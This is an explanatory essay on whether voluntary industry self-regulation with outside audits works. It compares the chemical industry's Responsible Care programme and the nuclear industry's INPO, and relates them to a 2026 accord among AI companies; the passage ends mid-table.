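# Voluntary industry self-regulation with outside audit: whether it works, and whether it lasts when it costs sales

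## How voluntary standards, audits and board oversight fit together

Industry self-regulation means rules of conduct that firms or their trade association write and apply to themselves without being required to by law. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994) cites a count of at least 500 such schemes in Australia alone, in fields from advertising to stock exchanges. Supporters like self-regulation because it is quick and cheap, and because the people who write the rules know the trade. Critics reply that the standards are usually weak and that any punishment is mild and secret. An outside auditor and a board with duties of its own might address these criticisms. Whether they do matters now because the leaders of six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord built on both in September 2026 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'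 AI development*, 2026).

### The four parts

A full programme has four parts. The firms write a standard. Managers in each firm turn it into procedures and follow them. An auditor checks whether they have done so, and a board of directors receives the findings and decides how to respond.

Responsible Care, for example, which the US chemical industry adopted in the late 1980s, began with only the first two parts properly in place. King and Lenox describe in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* how the trade association wrote ten guiding principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt them. Managers then chose their own targets and how to reach them. To check progress, each firm assessed itself once a year, had its chief executive sign the result, and sent it to the association.

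*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that train the most capable AI models, separates an auditor's work into verification and evaluation. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation measures or analyses the firm's systems and practices, which in an audit means comparing them with a standard. If a firm claims to test every batch it makes, the auditor verifies whether it does and evaluates whether the testing is adequate.

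Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the board, the executives and in some cases a regulator, while outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version. Directors would then be among the few people with both the full findings and the power to overrule a manager, so a board that files the report without acting on it wastes the audit. A weak standard also wastes it, since a firm can honestly pass an audit against a rule that requires almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the audits they propose need a meaningful standard and strong incentives to comply with it.

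### Who checks, and against what

The simplest check is for a firm to review itself. Its staff know more about the product than any outsider will, but they work for people who want to ship it. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early, and to groupthink, where staff keep their doubts to themselves.

Customers and peers can also check firms. Two of the Responsible Care codes call on members to audit their suppliers and customers, and in 1996 the association added a programme in which people from other chemical firms reviewed each member's management. These reviewers understand the business, but they also have reasons to be lenient, since a customer wants its supplies and a peer expects its own review next year.

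In a third-party audit, a body that is neither the firm nor its customer checks the firm against a standard. The audit often ends in certification, a formal statement that the firm meets the standard, usually valid for a fixed period. Responsible Care adopted third-party certification in 2005, according to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Every member had to obtain a certificate by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. Third parties are more independent than colleagues or peers, though the firm often still pays them. They also tend to see less. Brundage and colleagues write that AI companies' own statements draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outside assessors are more credible but often lack the access they need to judge the risk.

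How much these checks can reveal depends on the kind of standard. A process standard covers whether procedures exist and whether people follow them, while an outcome standard covers the harm or conduct that results. The Responsible Care codes were process standards. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount. King and Lenox observe that a firm could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices or by redesigning its production, and an honest auditor would have to pass the firm in either case.

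Outcome standards don't suit every industry, because serious harm is often too rare to measure firm by firm. Li and colleagues assembled 21,741 yearly records from 1,460 US chemical plants and found 150 work-related accidents serious enough to appear in the federal safety agency's accident database. That is about one accident per plant every 145 years. A plant's having no accidents during a three-year certificate is therefore very weak evidence that it is safe, and an auditor has to look at its procedures instead. Emissions are easier to judge by outcome, because a plant produces them all the time and they can be measured. The choice of standard therefore depends partly on the kind of harm an industry does.

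### What "effective" can mean

People who disagree about whether a programme is effective are sometimes answering different questions: whether the firm follows the rule, whether it behaves differently than it would have without the programme, and whether harm falls.

The answers can differ. The firm that saves office paper follows the rule, but it may have planned to save paper anyway, and the river stays as dirty as before. Harm can also fall for reasons unrelated to the programme. King and Lenox report that the US chemical industry's toxic emissions, weighted by how poisonous each chemical is, fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. Responsible Care was in place for most of those years, but laws and technology also changed, so the fall alone doesn't show how much of it Responsible Care caused.

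An audit mostly provides evidence of whether a firm follows the rule. Judging whether the programme changed anything requires guessing what members would have done without it, and non-members are usually a poor guide because firms choose whether to join. In the data of Li and colleagues, plants in Responsible Care had an accident in 0.81 per cent of plant-years, against 0.64 per cent for other chemical plants. But the member plants were larger and belonged to bigger firms, and more can go wrong at a large plant, so the higher rate doesn't show that membership made plants more dangerous.

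The bias can also give the programme credit for care that came before it, because firms that are already careful may join when membership costs them little. Other firms may join for the good name and do very little, which Li and colleagues consider possible because the association had never expelled a member for breaking the code. Nobody can tell from the raw gap which kind of firm dominates.

Difference-in-differences partly avoids this problem by comparing changes instead of levels. In an invented example, members have 10 accidents per thousand plant-years before a new rule and 7 after it, while non-members go from 8 to 6. Members still look worse if we compare levels after the rule. Their rate fell by 3, but the non-members' rate fell by 2 without the rule, so the rule's estimated effect is 3 − 2 = 1 fewer accident per thousand plant-years.

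Li and colleagues apply this to the 2005 certification requirement, with an equation that has roughly this form:

accidents at plant *i* in year *t* = δ × (certification required) + β × (past inspections, penalties and so on) + plant effect + year effect + error

The plant effect absorbs a plant's constant features, such as its basic technology, and the year effect absorbs changes that affect the whole industry at once, such as a new regulation. δ then measures the extra change among members after 2005. The method assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without the rule, which is false if, for instance, firms join just when they were about to modernise. Li and colleagues therefore also model which firms join, using traits such as the size of the parent company, and correct the accident estimate accordingly.

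### Why firms join and why they cheat

The main reason to join is that firms share a reputation, so one firm's failure damages every firm in the industry. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the whole chemical industry's reputation fell. King and Lenox cite industry polls which found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. No firm could repair the industry's reputation alone, however clean its own plants were.

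Fear of stricter laws also leads firms to adopt voluntary standards. Gunningham describes Responsible Care as partly an attempt to reduce demands for tighter regulation. A certificate can also help a firm win contracts with governments or cautious businesses. Membership offers some protection after an accident, because the firm can point to the code and argue that it followed accepted practice.

These motives are stronger for some firms than for others. King and Lenox found that chemical companies were more likely to belong if they were larger, had better-known names or did little besides chemicals. A company like DuPont depends so much on the industry's reputation that it may gain from joining even if others do nothing. General Electric also made chemicals, but few people thought of it as a chemical company, so it probably had less to gain.

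A free rider benefits from a programme's good name without bearing the cost of keeping its rules. It can stay outside and benefit as the industry's image improves, or it can join, display the certificate and skip the expensive requirements. Joining without complying is more damaging, because outsiders then cannot tell the firm from members that follow the rules. King and Lenox call this effect a "smoke screen".

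Adverse selection concerns who joins a programme. Firms with poor records gain most from a respectable name, so a programme that admits anyone will tend to attract them. There is some evidence of this in Responsible Care, where firms that polluted more than their size and line of business would predict were more likely to be members in 1990. King and Lenox caution that members may have reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier than they were.

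Brundage and colleagues worry that if only some AI developers accept audits, those developers will bear the cost while the least cautious ones still put the public at risk. Even a firm that wants to behave well therefore has to consider whether its competitors will accept audits too.

### When a firm keeps a limit

A simple condition puts these pressures side by side. It is this reference's own illustration, and it comes from none of the works named here. A firm keeps a limit while

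L < p × S + R

where L is the yearly profit the firm loses by keeping the limit, p is the chance that someone finds a breach, S is the penalty if they do, and R is what the firm itself gains from protecting the shared reputation. S covers anything the firm loses on discovery, including fines, expulsion and departing customers. The condition treats managers as people who compare expected sums of money a year at a time, which is crude but good enough to show how the parts interact. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

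| Situation | L | p | S | R | p × S + R | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak audit | 50 | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 30 | Breaks the limit |
| Better audit | 50 | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 60 | Keeps it |
| Better audit, but a rival breaks ranks | 80 | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 60 | Breaks it again |
| Perfect audit, almost no penalty | 50 | 1.0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | Breaks it |

The better audit works until a rival drops its own limit and starts taking customers. The audit hasn't changed, but the company now loses more sales by keeping its limit.

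Audit raises only p, so it achieves nothing where S is close to zero. Rearranging the condition shows that the firm keeps the limit only if p is greater than (L − R) / S. With the numbers above, the auditor has to catch more than 40 per cent of breaches when L is 50, and more than 70 per cent when L is 80. If S is smaller than L − R, the required chance is above 100 per cent, so no audit can make the firm keep the limit. Publishing the findings may help, but only if customers, investors or officials then do something the firm dislikes, and that reaction is part of S. Trade associations often struggle to impose penalties themselves, partly because antitrust law restricts how far competitors may punish one another. They do have softer means, and King and Lenox mention the embarrassment of a chief executive whose firm turns out to be the laggard in a closed meeting of chief executives.

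Free riding weakens a firm's incentive to restrain itself. Suppose there are 20 similar firms and one firm's restraint is worth 10 to each of them. The restraint costs that firm 50 and gains the industry 200, but the firm counts only its own 10 when it decides. It also loses the profit this year, while the reputational gain is spread over many years and may never be visible. Gunningham regards the pull of short-term profit as the largest single obstacle to schemes like Responsible Care. A board might correct for this if its directors take a longer view than the managers do, or if they penalize the manager responsible for a breach, but the directors might also share the managers' view of the quarterly results.

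People who study these programmes fall into roughly three camps, according to what they expect of p, S and R. Some hold that an industry can police itself when its firms know that one firm's failure would hurt them all, because R is then large and firms press one another to comply. Their best example is the institute that US nuclear operators set up to inspect one another's plants. Others hold that audited codes change little, because weak firms join for the reputation and auditors certify procedures without much change in conduct. The third camp, which includes Gunningham, thinks codes can work only with a government backstop, meaning a regulator or statute that can punish a firm or replace the programme, because S is otherwise too small to matter. The camps disagree about whether an auditor will report a breach by the firm that pays it, whether a board that receives the report will act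 on it, and whether firms that kept to a limit while it was cheap will still do so once it costs them sales.

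## The view that an industry can police itself: US nuclear power

Supporters of self-regulation argue that an industry's engineers and managers understand it better than any official can. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, accepted part of this argument. In a technically complex industry, few people know enough to judge whether a firm is working safely, and an industry body can match the salaries companies pay them, which governments often can't. It can also act as soon as its members agree, while a US regulator has to draft a rule, take public comments and defend the result in court if someone sues.

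Supporters also think an industry can demand more than the legal minimum. James Ellis, then head of the nuclear industry's self-regulatory institute, told the commission in 2010 that the institute's success depended on promoting excellence instead of compliance, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Firms have a selfish reason to accept such demands. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the head of Detroit Edison told other nuclear chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak (2012) explain in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that a country could close all its reactors after one accident because it can get electricity from other sources.

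Some people now make a similar case for AI. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono says in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) that the Accord is in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, though it leaves questions unanswered. Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026) argues that the market will enforce it, because a company that releases unsafe AI risks lawsuits and lost customers. The company signatories were Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. They endorsed the statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*, 2026). Some of them may still think more is needed, and Zuckerberg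 called the Accord "a start". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which Musk described as "generally grading each other's homework". American nuclear utilities have done something close to that for more than forty years.

### How the nuclear institute works

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In his history *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees presents what followed as a surprising success for self-regulation.

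INPO is a non-profit funded by the utilities, each of which pays according to how many reactors it owns. In 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million. Its board consists of utility executives, mostly chief executives, so the people who oversee the inspectors also run the plants. The founders first wanted directors from outside the industry, but gave this up because the utilities might not have accepted such a board's authority. Taylor and Wolak call independence "somewhat of a challenge" for INPO.

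INPO stays out of lobbying. When one body both lobbies and sets safety standards, the standards can suffer. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for drilling while lobbying against regulation, and an industry representative told the Oil Spill Commission that the institute's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator".

About every two years a team of around 20 people inspects each nuclear site. A third are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third come from other utilities for that one inspection. Peer reviewers in Responsible Care had reason to go easy on one another, and nuclear peers may do the same, but they work beside permanent inspectors, and a peer who overlooks a fault leaves his own employer exposed to the consequences of the next accident.

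The team spends two weeks analysing the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up the results and reviewing them with INPO's president. Its members examine equipment, maintenance and management, and they watch operators handle events in a simulator. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to treat safety as box-ticking. The plant must then explain how it will address each problem, and INPO monitors poor performers more closely.

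Each site also gets a grade from 1, the best, to 5, which means operational problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown. The Oil Spill Commission reported that about 40 per cent of sites had a 1, 40 to 50 per cent a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

At a conference each year, usually in November, INPO's president meets privately with the utility chief executives and shows them every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 has to explain it on the spot. One chief executive, whom Rees quotes, said that those at the top of the list puff up with pride, while those with fours and fives sit through a frank discussion of their problems. He called it "management by embarrassment". At the conference dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants that got a 1. The commission says the purpose of sharing the grades is to present the facts, not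 to shame anyone, and the other companies do lend staff to a struggling plant. Still, much of the pressure to improve seems to come from embarrassment.

Insurance adds a financial penalty. Utilities insure their plants against damage and lost production through a company they own jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges lower premiums for sites with INPO's top grades. Its staff can read the grades at INPO's office but can't take copies. INPO membership is voluntary in law, but the insurer requires each utility to stay in or show how it will get equivalent oversight. When the commission reported, no utility had tried the alternative, and the insurer's board would quickly have discussed withdrawing cover from one that left.

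### Peach Bottom

INPO has no legal power to close a plant or dismiss anyone. As evidence of its influence, supporters most often cite the case of Peach Bottom, a plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems, including employees asleep on the job. They blamed management for failing to enforce standards and the company for failing to support changes. A year later, a second evaluation again found serious problems. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the company's chief executive and met him privately, but the next evaluation still found many faults.

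INPO then assembled an industry panel, which harshly criticised the company's senior managers. The board pushed its top managers into early retirement in 1988. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms, and safety and reliability at the plant improved.

Taylor and Wolak describe a stalemate that the industry panel broke, but they leave out an important event that the Oil Spill Commission reports. Before the panel intervened, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, had ordered the plant to shut down, partly because of INPO's concerns. Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, which the INPO panel condemned as seriously flawed.

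It is impossible to know from Peach Bottom whether embarrassment alone would have led the board to remove the company's managers. INPO had pressed the company for more than two years with inspections, letters and meetings, and the managers had kept their jobs. By the time the board removed them, the plant was idle and the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen it. INPO probably still mattered a great deal, since its panel told the directors that the managers were the problem, and a board may find that easier to accept from fellow utility executives than from a regulator.

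### Why the reports are secret

INPO originally sent its plant evaluations to the whole industry, hoping that exposure would shame poor performers, but this made the people writing them more cautious. Rees read dozens of the reports, noticed their tact, and concluded that the writers were "pulling their punches" because the chief executives INPO answered to were nervous about what blunt written criticism might do to them.

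INPO therefore began sending each report only to the plant's owner, including its chief executive. Ellis said this led to more candid discussion of problems. The other chief executives still see the grades in the closed meeting, and INPO passes lessons to other plants without naming the site. It also alerts the NRC if it finds serious problems at a plant.

The public depends on the NRC to disclose the problems that INPO finds. In 1993 the Critical Mass project, an anti-nuclear group founded by Ralph Nader, obtained confidential INPO reports and compared them with the NRC's public reports. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the group calculated that the NRC had mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings INPO found, although NRC inspectors had access to INPO's findings.

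The group opposed nuclear power, and the NRC objected to the comparison. In a letter to a senator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1994) explained that its public assessments summarised 12 to 24 months of inspections, while an INPO report listed detailed observations from a visit of about two weeks, so some omissions were to be expected. But the NRC's own policy also told staff that they should not normally cite or follow up INPO's specific findings unless those findings raised a significant safety issue. The review found that a supervisor who should have read INPO's report on the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had not, and that similar lapses had occurred elsewhere.

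Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether plants with bad grades go on to have more accidents, or whether plants with good grades deserve them. People who live near a reactor have to trust INPO's judgement without knowing what grade it gave the plant.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors became more reliable. Taylor and Wolak report that their average capacity factor, a plant's yearly output divided by what it would produce at full power all year, rose from under 50 per cent in the early 1970s to almost 91 per cent in 2010. INPO didn't exist for the first part of that rise, and Ellis claimed a smaller improvement, from about 63 per cent in the 1980s. He also said that automatic shutdowns at a typical reactor had fallen from about seven a year to none, and that workers' routine exposure to radiation had dropped to a sixth of its earlier level.

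The country also had no further major nuclear accidents, but even if they happened once every thirty years on average, about 37 per cent of thirty-year periods would have none. Unplanned outages are far more common, so they better show whether anything changed.

David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), whose work Taylor and Wolak summarise, modelled how long each US plant ran before an unplanned outage. They found that the chance of an outage at any given moment fell significantly after Three Mile Island, and fell most at the plants that had been worst before. Plants had already been getting more reliable as they gained experience, but they improved faster after the accident.

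It is hard to tell how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every US nuclear utility belongs to it, so a difference-in-differences study like the one on Responsible Care would have no non-members to compare them with. Taylor and Wolak offer several explanations for the improvement but don't estimate how much each contributed.

One is the NRC, which changed its own oversight after the same accident. Another is mergers, which cut the number of companies operating US reactors from 45 in 1995 to 25 by about 2012 and put more plants under experienced operators with common procedures. Taylor and Wolak cite a comparison with France, where standard designs and owners with many plants led to efficient operation much earlier.

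Owners also had more to gain from output. Under a 1988 agreement for the Diablo Canyon plant in California, the state fixed the price of the plant's electricity well above its running cost, so every extra hour of operation added profit. Other states adopted similar schemes. Later, many owners began selling into wholesale markets, where an idle reactor earns nothing. These arrangements gave owners a financial reason to avoid outages even without pressure from INPO.

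David and his colleagues published in 1996, before the largest mergers and before most wholesale markets opened, so neither mergers nor markets can explain much of the fall in outages they found. That leaves INPO, the NRC and the early incentive schemes as possible causes. The worst plants may have made large gains because the closed meeting shamed their chief executives into action. But the NRC may also have concentrated on those plants, or some of them may have been unlucky before. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, though nobody has shown how much.

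### Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers at Davis-Besse found a hole the size of an American football in the top of the reactor vessel, the steel container around the nuclear core. Water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten away the metal. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a campaign group, cites an NRC estimate that the plant had come closer to a meltdown than any other US reactor since Three Mile Island. Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years.

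INPO seems to have rated the plant highly. Andrew Kadak, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in a 2006 course note, *Davis Besse Assignment* (MIT OpenCourseWare), that Davis-Besse had been "an INPO 1 plant". Given the deep problems in the plant's management and safety culture, he thought the grade showed that INPO had no effective evaluation programme. Kadak gives no date for the grade, and INPO doesn't publish grades, so his claim is hard to check.

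One earlier evaluation is better documented because it leaked. In January 1993 INPO made five findings about Davis-Besse, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later described:

- Operators had some difficulty with simulated emergencies because of weak teamwork and communication.
- The plant reported some equipment failures late or not at all.
- It hadn't reliably established how accurately it measured workers' radiation doses.
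- Many radiation control technicians didn't know the lessons of past overexposures elsewhere.
- The plant qualified radiation workers without testing their practical skills well enough.

INPO put none of these findings in the report's executive summary, which listed only strengths, so a chief executive who read only the summary would have learned of no problems. The findings did not concern corrosion, and INPO made them nine years before the hole was found, so they aren't good evidence that its inspectors missed the leak. Their omission from the summary does suggest that INPO could still be gentle with an owner after it stopped circulating reports to the industry.

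The government missed the problem too. In April 2002, a month after the discovery, the NRC held a public meeting near the plant to present its assessment of the previous year, which rated Davis-Besse among the best performers in the country. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the NRC had also let the plant delay a shutdown that was meant for inspecting tubes for cracks. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Schaefer (2002), in *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*, that the NRC had given the plant little attention for several years because other plants needed so much. A plant's good reputation can make overseers less curious about it, whether they work for the industry or the government.

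INPO was much harsher afterwards. In a confidential report that reached the New York Times in November 2002, it blamed the damage on the company for putting production ahead of safety and warned other utilities that they might have the same problem. Supporters of self-regulation expect this kind of criticism from insiders, but INPO made it after the damage had happened.

Davis-Besse also exposes a weakness in the evidence for INPO's success. The hole caused no problems while the reactor was running, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. A plant can therefore produce plenty of electricity and have few outages while a serious danger develops. The average score on INPO's performance index, which combines measures such as output and automatic shutdowns, almost doubled between 1995 and 2004, a period that includes the whole affair.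 The index shows that plants ran more smoothly, but a company that postpones inspections to keep producing can score well for years.

### When staying open pays too well

Taylor and Wolak worry that market prices will give owners stronger reasons to take such risks. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor costs $15 to run for each megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity. At $55 per MWh, which was around the average wholesale price when they wrote, an hour of operation earns:

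($55 − $15) × 1,000 = $40,000

Prices can rise much higher when electricity is scarce. In Texas they reached $3,000 per MWh in the summer of 2011, at which an hour earns:

($3,000 − $15) × 1,000 = $2,985,000

One hour at the high price is worth about as much as three days at the ordinary price. If an engineer finds a possible fault on a high-price day, the owner has a strong reason to keep the reactor running until evening.

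Kadak estimates that Davis-Besse cost its owner $600 million to over $1 billion. Using the lower figure, an owner who cared only about money would run a doubtful reactor for another hour at the ordinary electricity price if the chance of causing such a loss were below 1 in 15,000. At the high price, the owner would accept a chance of nearly 1 in 200. In the condition L < p × S + R from the previous section, L has risen about 75-fold for that hour, while the chance of discovery and the penalty have stayed the same.

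Under the older system, regulators set prices so that a utility could recover its reasonable costs, and an owner who kept a doubtful reactor running during a shortage earned no windfall. INPO built its authority while this system was still the norm. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, names other favourable conditions: utilities served separate regions and competed little, they used nearly identical technology, and they had no trade secrets to protect from one another's inspectors. He calls self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient", and the Oil Spill Commission likewise regards it as a supplement to government. Taylor and Wolak don't expect high prices to endanger the whole fleet at once, since prices differ by place and hour. But one accident could still close the other plants, and fear of that keeps the utilities cooperating through INPO.

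### The new reactor companies

That fear is weaker among companies that have never run a reactor. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (April 2026) reported that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Every utility with a working nuclear plant was still an INPO member. Many of the newcomers were start-ups that had designs but no plant to inspect, so some may have had little reason to join yet.

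Several companies left open the possibility of joining INPO. Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and had begun talks with another five, though it had not yet spoken to some of the companies in the pilot. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, thought newcomers were more likely to see INPO as red tape because they hadn't experienced the gains in reliability that older operators attribute to it. Insurers may change the newcomers' minds, since they consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

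The pilot programme aimed to have reactors running by 4 July 2026, which left little time for persuasion. Ho Nieh, chair of the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh had also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections of power plants.

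## The view that audited codes change little: the chemical industry

The chemical industry was much larger and more competitive than nuclear power. King and Lenox's data for 1987 to 1996 cover about 1,500 American firms with 3,606 plants. Sceptics expect a voluntary code in such an industry to change very little, even if an outside auditor checks compliance.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, takes a similar view of AI. In November 2026 Canada joined a French-led declaration on AI safety, which companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also endorsed. He told Global News that he had nothing against the text, but that without "teeth" and regulators to follow up, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before." Because he wants regulators, his view is also close to that of the camp that insists on a government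 backstop.

### Why sceptics expect so little

Sceptics worry first about adverse selection, the tendency of dirtier companies to join. King and Lenox also found it between branches of the industry. Companies in the dirtier branches were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, perhaps because they faced a greater risk of a harmful accident or lawsuit. The code does harm if such a company spends less on pollution control than it did before joining, which it can do once outsiders watch it less closely.

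Members also had little reason to fear punishment. A member of the trade association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never carried out its stated policy of expelling companies that persistently ignored the code.

Some sceptics think the main purpose of a code is to delay laws. An early version of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger) cites Givel, who used previously confidential documents from the association to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If so, it didn't work for long. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites figures showing that laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of the programme's activities in 1988 and 75 per cent in 2002. The code may still have delayed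 some of those laws, but nobody knows what Congress would have passed without it.

King and Lenox also compare chemical companies with fishermen. Fishermen who overfish lose their own catch, so a fishermen's union has to protect the fish. Pollution hurts chemical companies mostly by damaging their reputation, and their association can work to improve that reputation without reducing pollution.

Some evidence suggests that the industry's reputation did recover. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical firm's accident harmed other firms more after a major crisis in the industry, then less after the industry set up its self-regulatory programme. Supporters can take this as proof that shared reputation is valuable and that a code can protect it. But a firm that suffers less from its rivals' accidents also has less reason to press those rivals to be careful,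 so a successful code may weaken firms' motive to enforce it.

### Responsible Care without an outside auditor

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, according to figures from the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council. The association launched Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. A firm that disliked the code could leave the association. By the late 1990s it had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output by volume.

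Members had to make their environmental, health and safety policies public, a requirement that outsiders could easily test. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, telephoned 192 member sites and asked nine questions about these policies. Li and colleagues, citing a 2000 article by Aseem Prakash, report that 58 per cent of the sites responded and that only 17 per cent of those (about 19 sites) answered every question.

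The peer reviewers who began work in 1996 checked only that a company had suitable management systems. They didn't measure its emissions or look for breaches of the law. When the campaign group repeated its calls in 1998, only 25 per cent of sites were willing and able to share the information the code required. The 1992 and 1998 figures may not measure the same thing, so we can't tell from them whether members had become more open. A telephone call is also a rough test, because the person who answers may not know the policy. Still, most sites didn't share the information when asked, though doing so costs much less than rebuilding a plant.

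### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox ran the first large statistical test. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which larger plants report how much of each listed chemical they release. Because chemicals differ in toxicity, they divided the pounds released of each one by the size of spill that triggers emergency action. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals, such as arsenic, and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol.

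King and Lenox then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. In an ordinary regression, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members'. When they gave each firm its own baseline to remove lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But this second test relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. The number of members rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

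King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the code began. The industry as a whole cut its emissions faster after 1990, but members kept roughly their old pace while non-members sped up. The code may have helped indirectly by drawing the attention of campaigners and officials to non-members. Members may also have had fewer easy cuts left than their figures suggested, if they had indeed reported their emissions more fully from the start.

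Firms choose whether to join a code, which can make the code look better or worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013).

To get around this, they used instrumental variables, here factors that push a firm to join without directly changing pollution at the plant under study. Suppose local officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Dow then has to do some of the work Responsible Care requires anyway, so joining costs it less and becomes more likely. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also comes under the code, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If pollution at that plant then changes, the code is a plausible cause.

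Their sample covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase would cancel nearly four years of that decline.

The size of this effect is uncertain. In the earlier version of the paper, which used 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no reliable change on average, and only some of their calculations showed a rise of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution relative to plant size. The method also fails if events in New Jersey directly affect plants in Louisiana. Dow might use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its Louisiana plants, which would make the code look better than it is, or it might move its dirtiest production to Louisiana, which would make the code look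 worse. I don't think the evidence is strong enough to say that Responsible Care increased pollution. But reducing pollution was one of its main promises, and neither Gamper-Rabindran and Finger nor King and Lenox found that it did so on average.

### Fewer accidents in the early years

The best evidence against the sceptics comes from the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* found that, between 1988 and 2001, membership significantly reduced workplace accidents that caused at least one death or put at least three people in hospital. The main estimate was about three fewer accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 per cent. When the researchers matched members with similar non-members, the fall was only 0.66 per 100 plants. Because the two estimates differ more than fourfold, the direction of the effect is more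 believable than its size.

A code might reduce accidents but not emissions because an explosion destroys the owner's equipment and stops production, while fumes mostly harm the neighbours. The profit a firm loses by keeping a safety rule, L in the condition L < p × S + R, may therefore be close to zero or even negative. If so, the firm doesn't need the threat of punishment. It may only need to learn what to do, which the code and the association's many workshops could teach it. Sceptics can accept this and still doubt that a code will make a firm act against its own interest.

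The benefit doesn't seem to have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to data from 1995–2010 and found that membership no longer made a significant difference to accidents. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that other chemical firms had caught up.

### What certification did to emissions

King and Lenox had hoped outside verification would separate clean firms from dirty ones and let the association punish the dirty ones. The association approved mandatory certification in June 2002, when outsiders had lost faith in the programme and some members were distancing themselves from it. From 2005, accredited auditing firms visited each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants.

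The change suits a difference-in-differences study because it applied to all members at once, but the result depends on what researchers measure. In the 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues first simply compared 935 plants and found that the gap in air emissions between members and non-members had narrowed by 58,000 pounds per plant. The narrower gap does not by itself show that certification worked, because members' emissions had not fallen at a faster rate than non-members'.

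An invented example shows how both can be true.

| | Before (pounds) | After (pounds) | Change (pounds) | Change (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member's plant | 150,000 | 120,000 | −30,000 | −20 |
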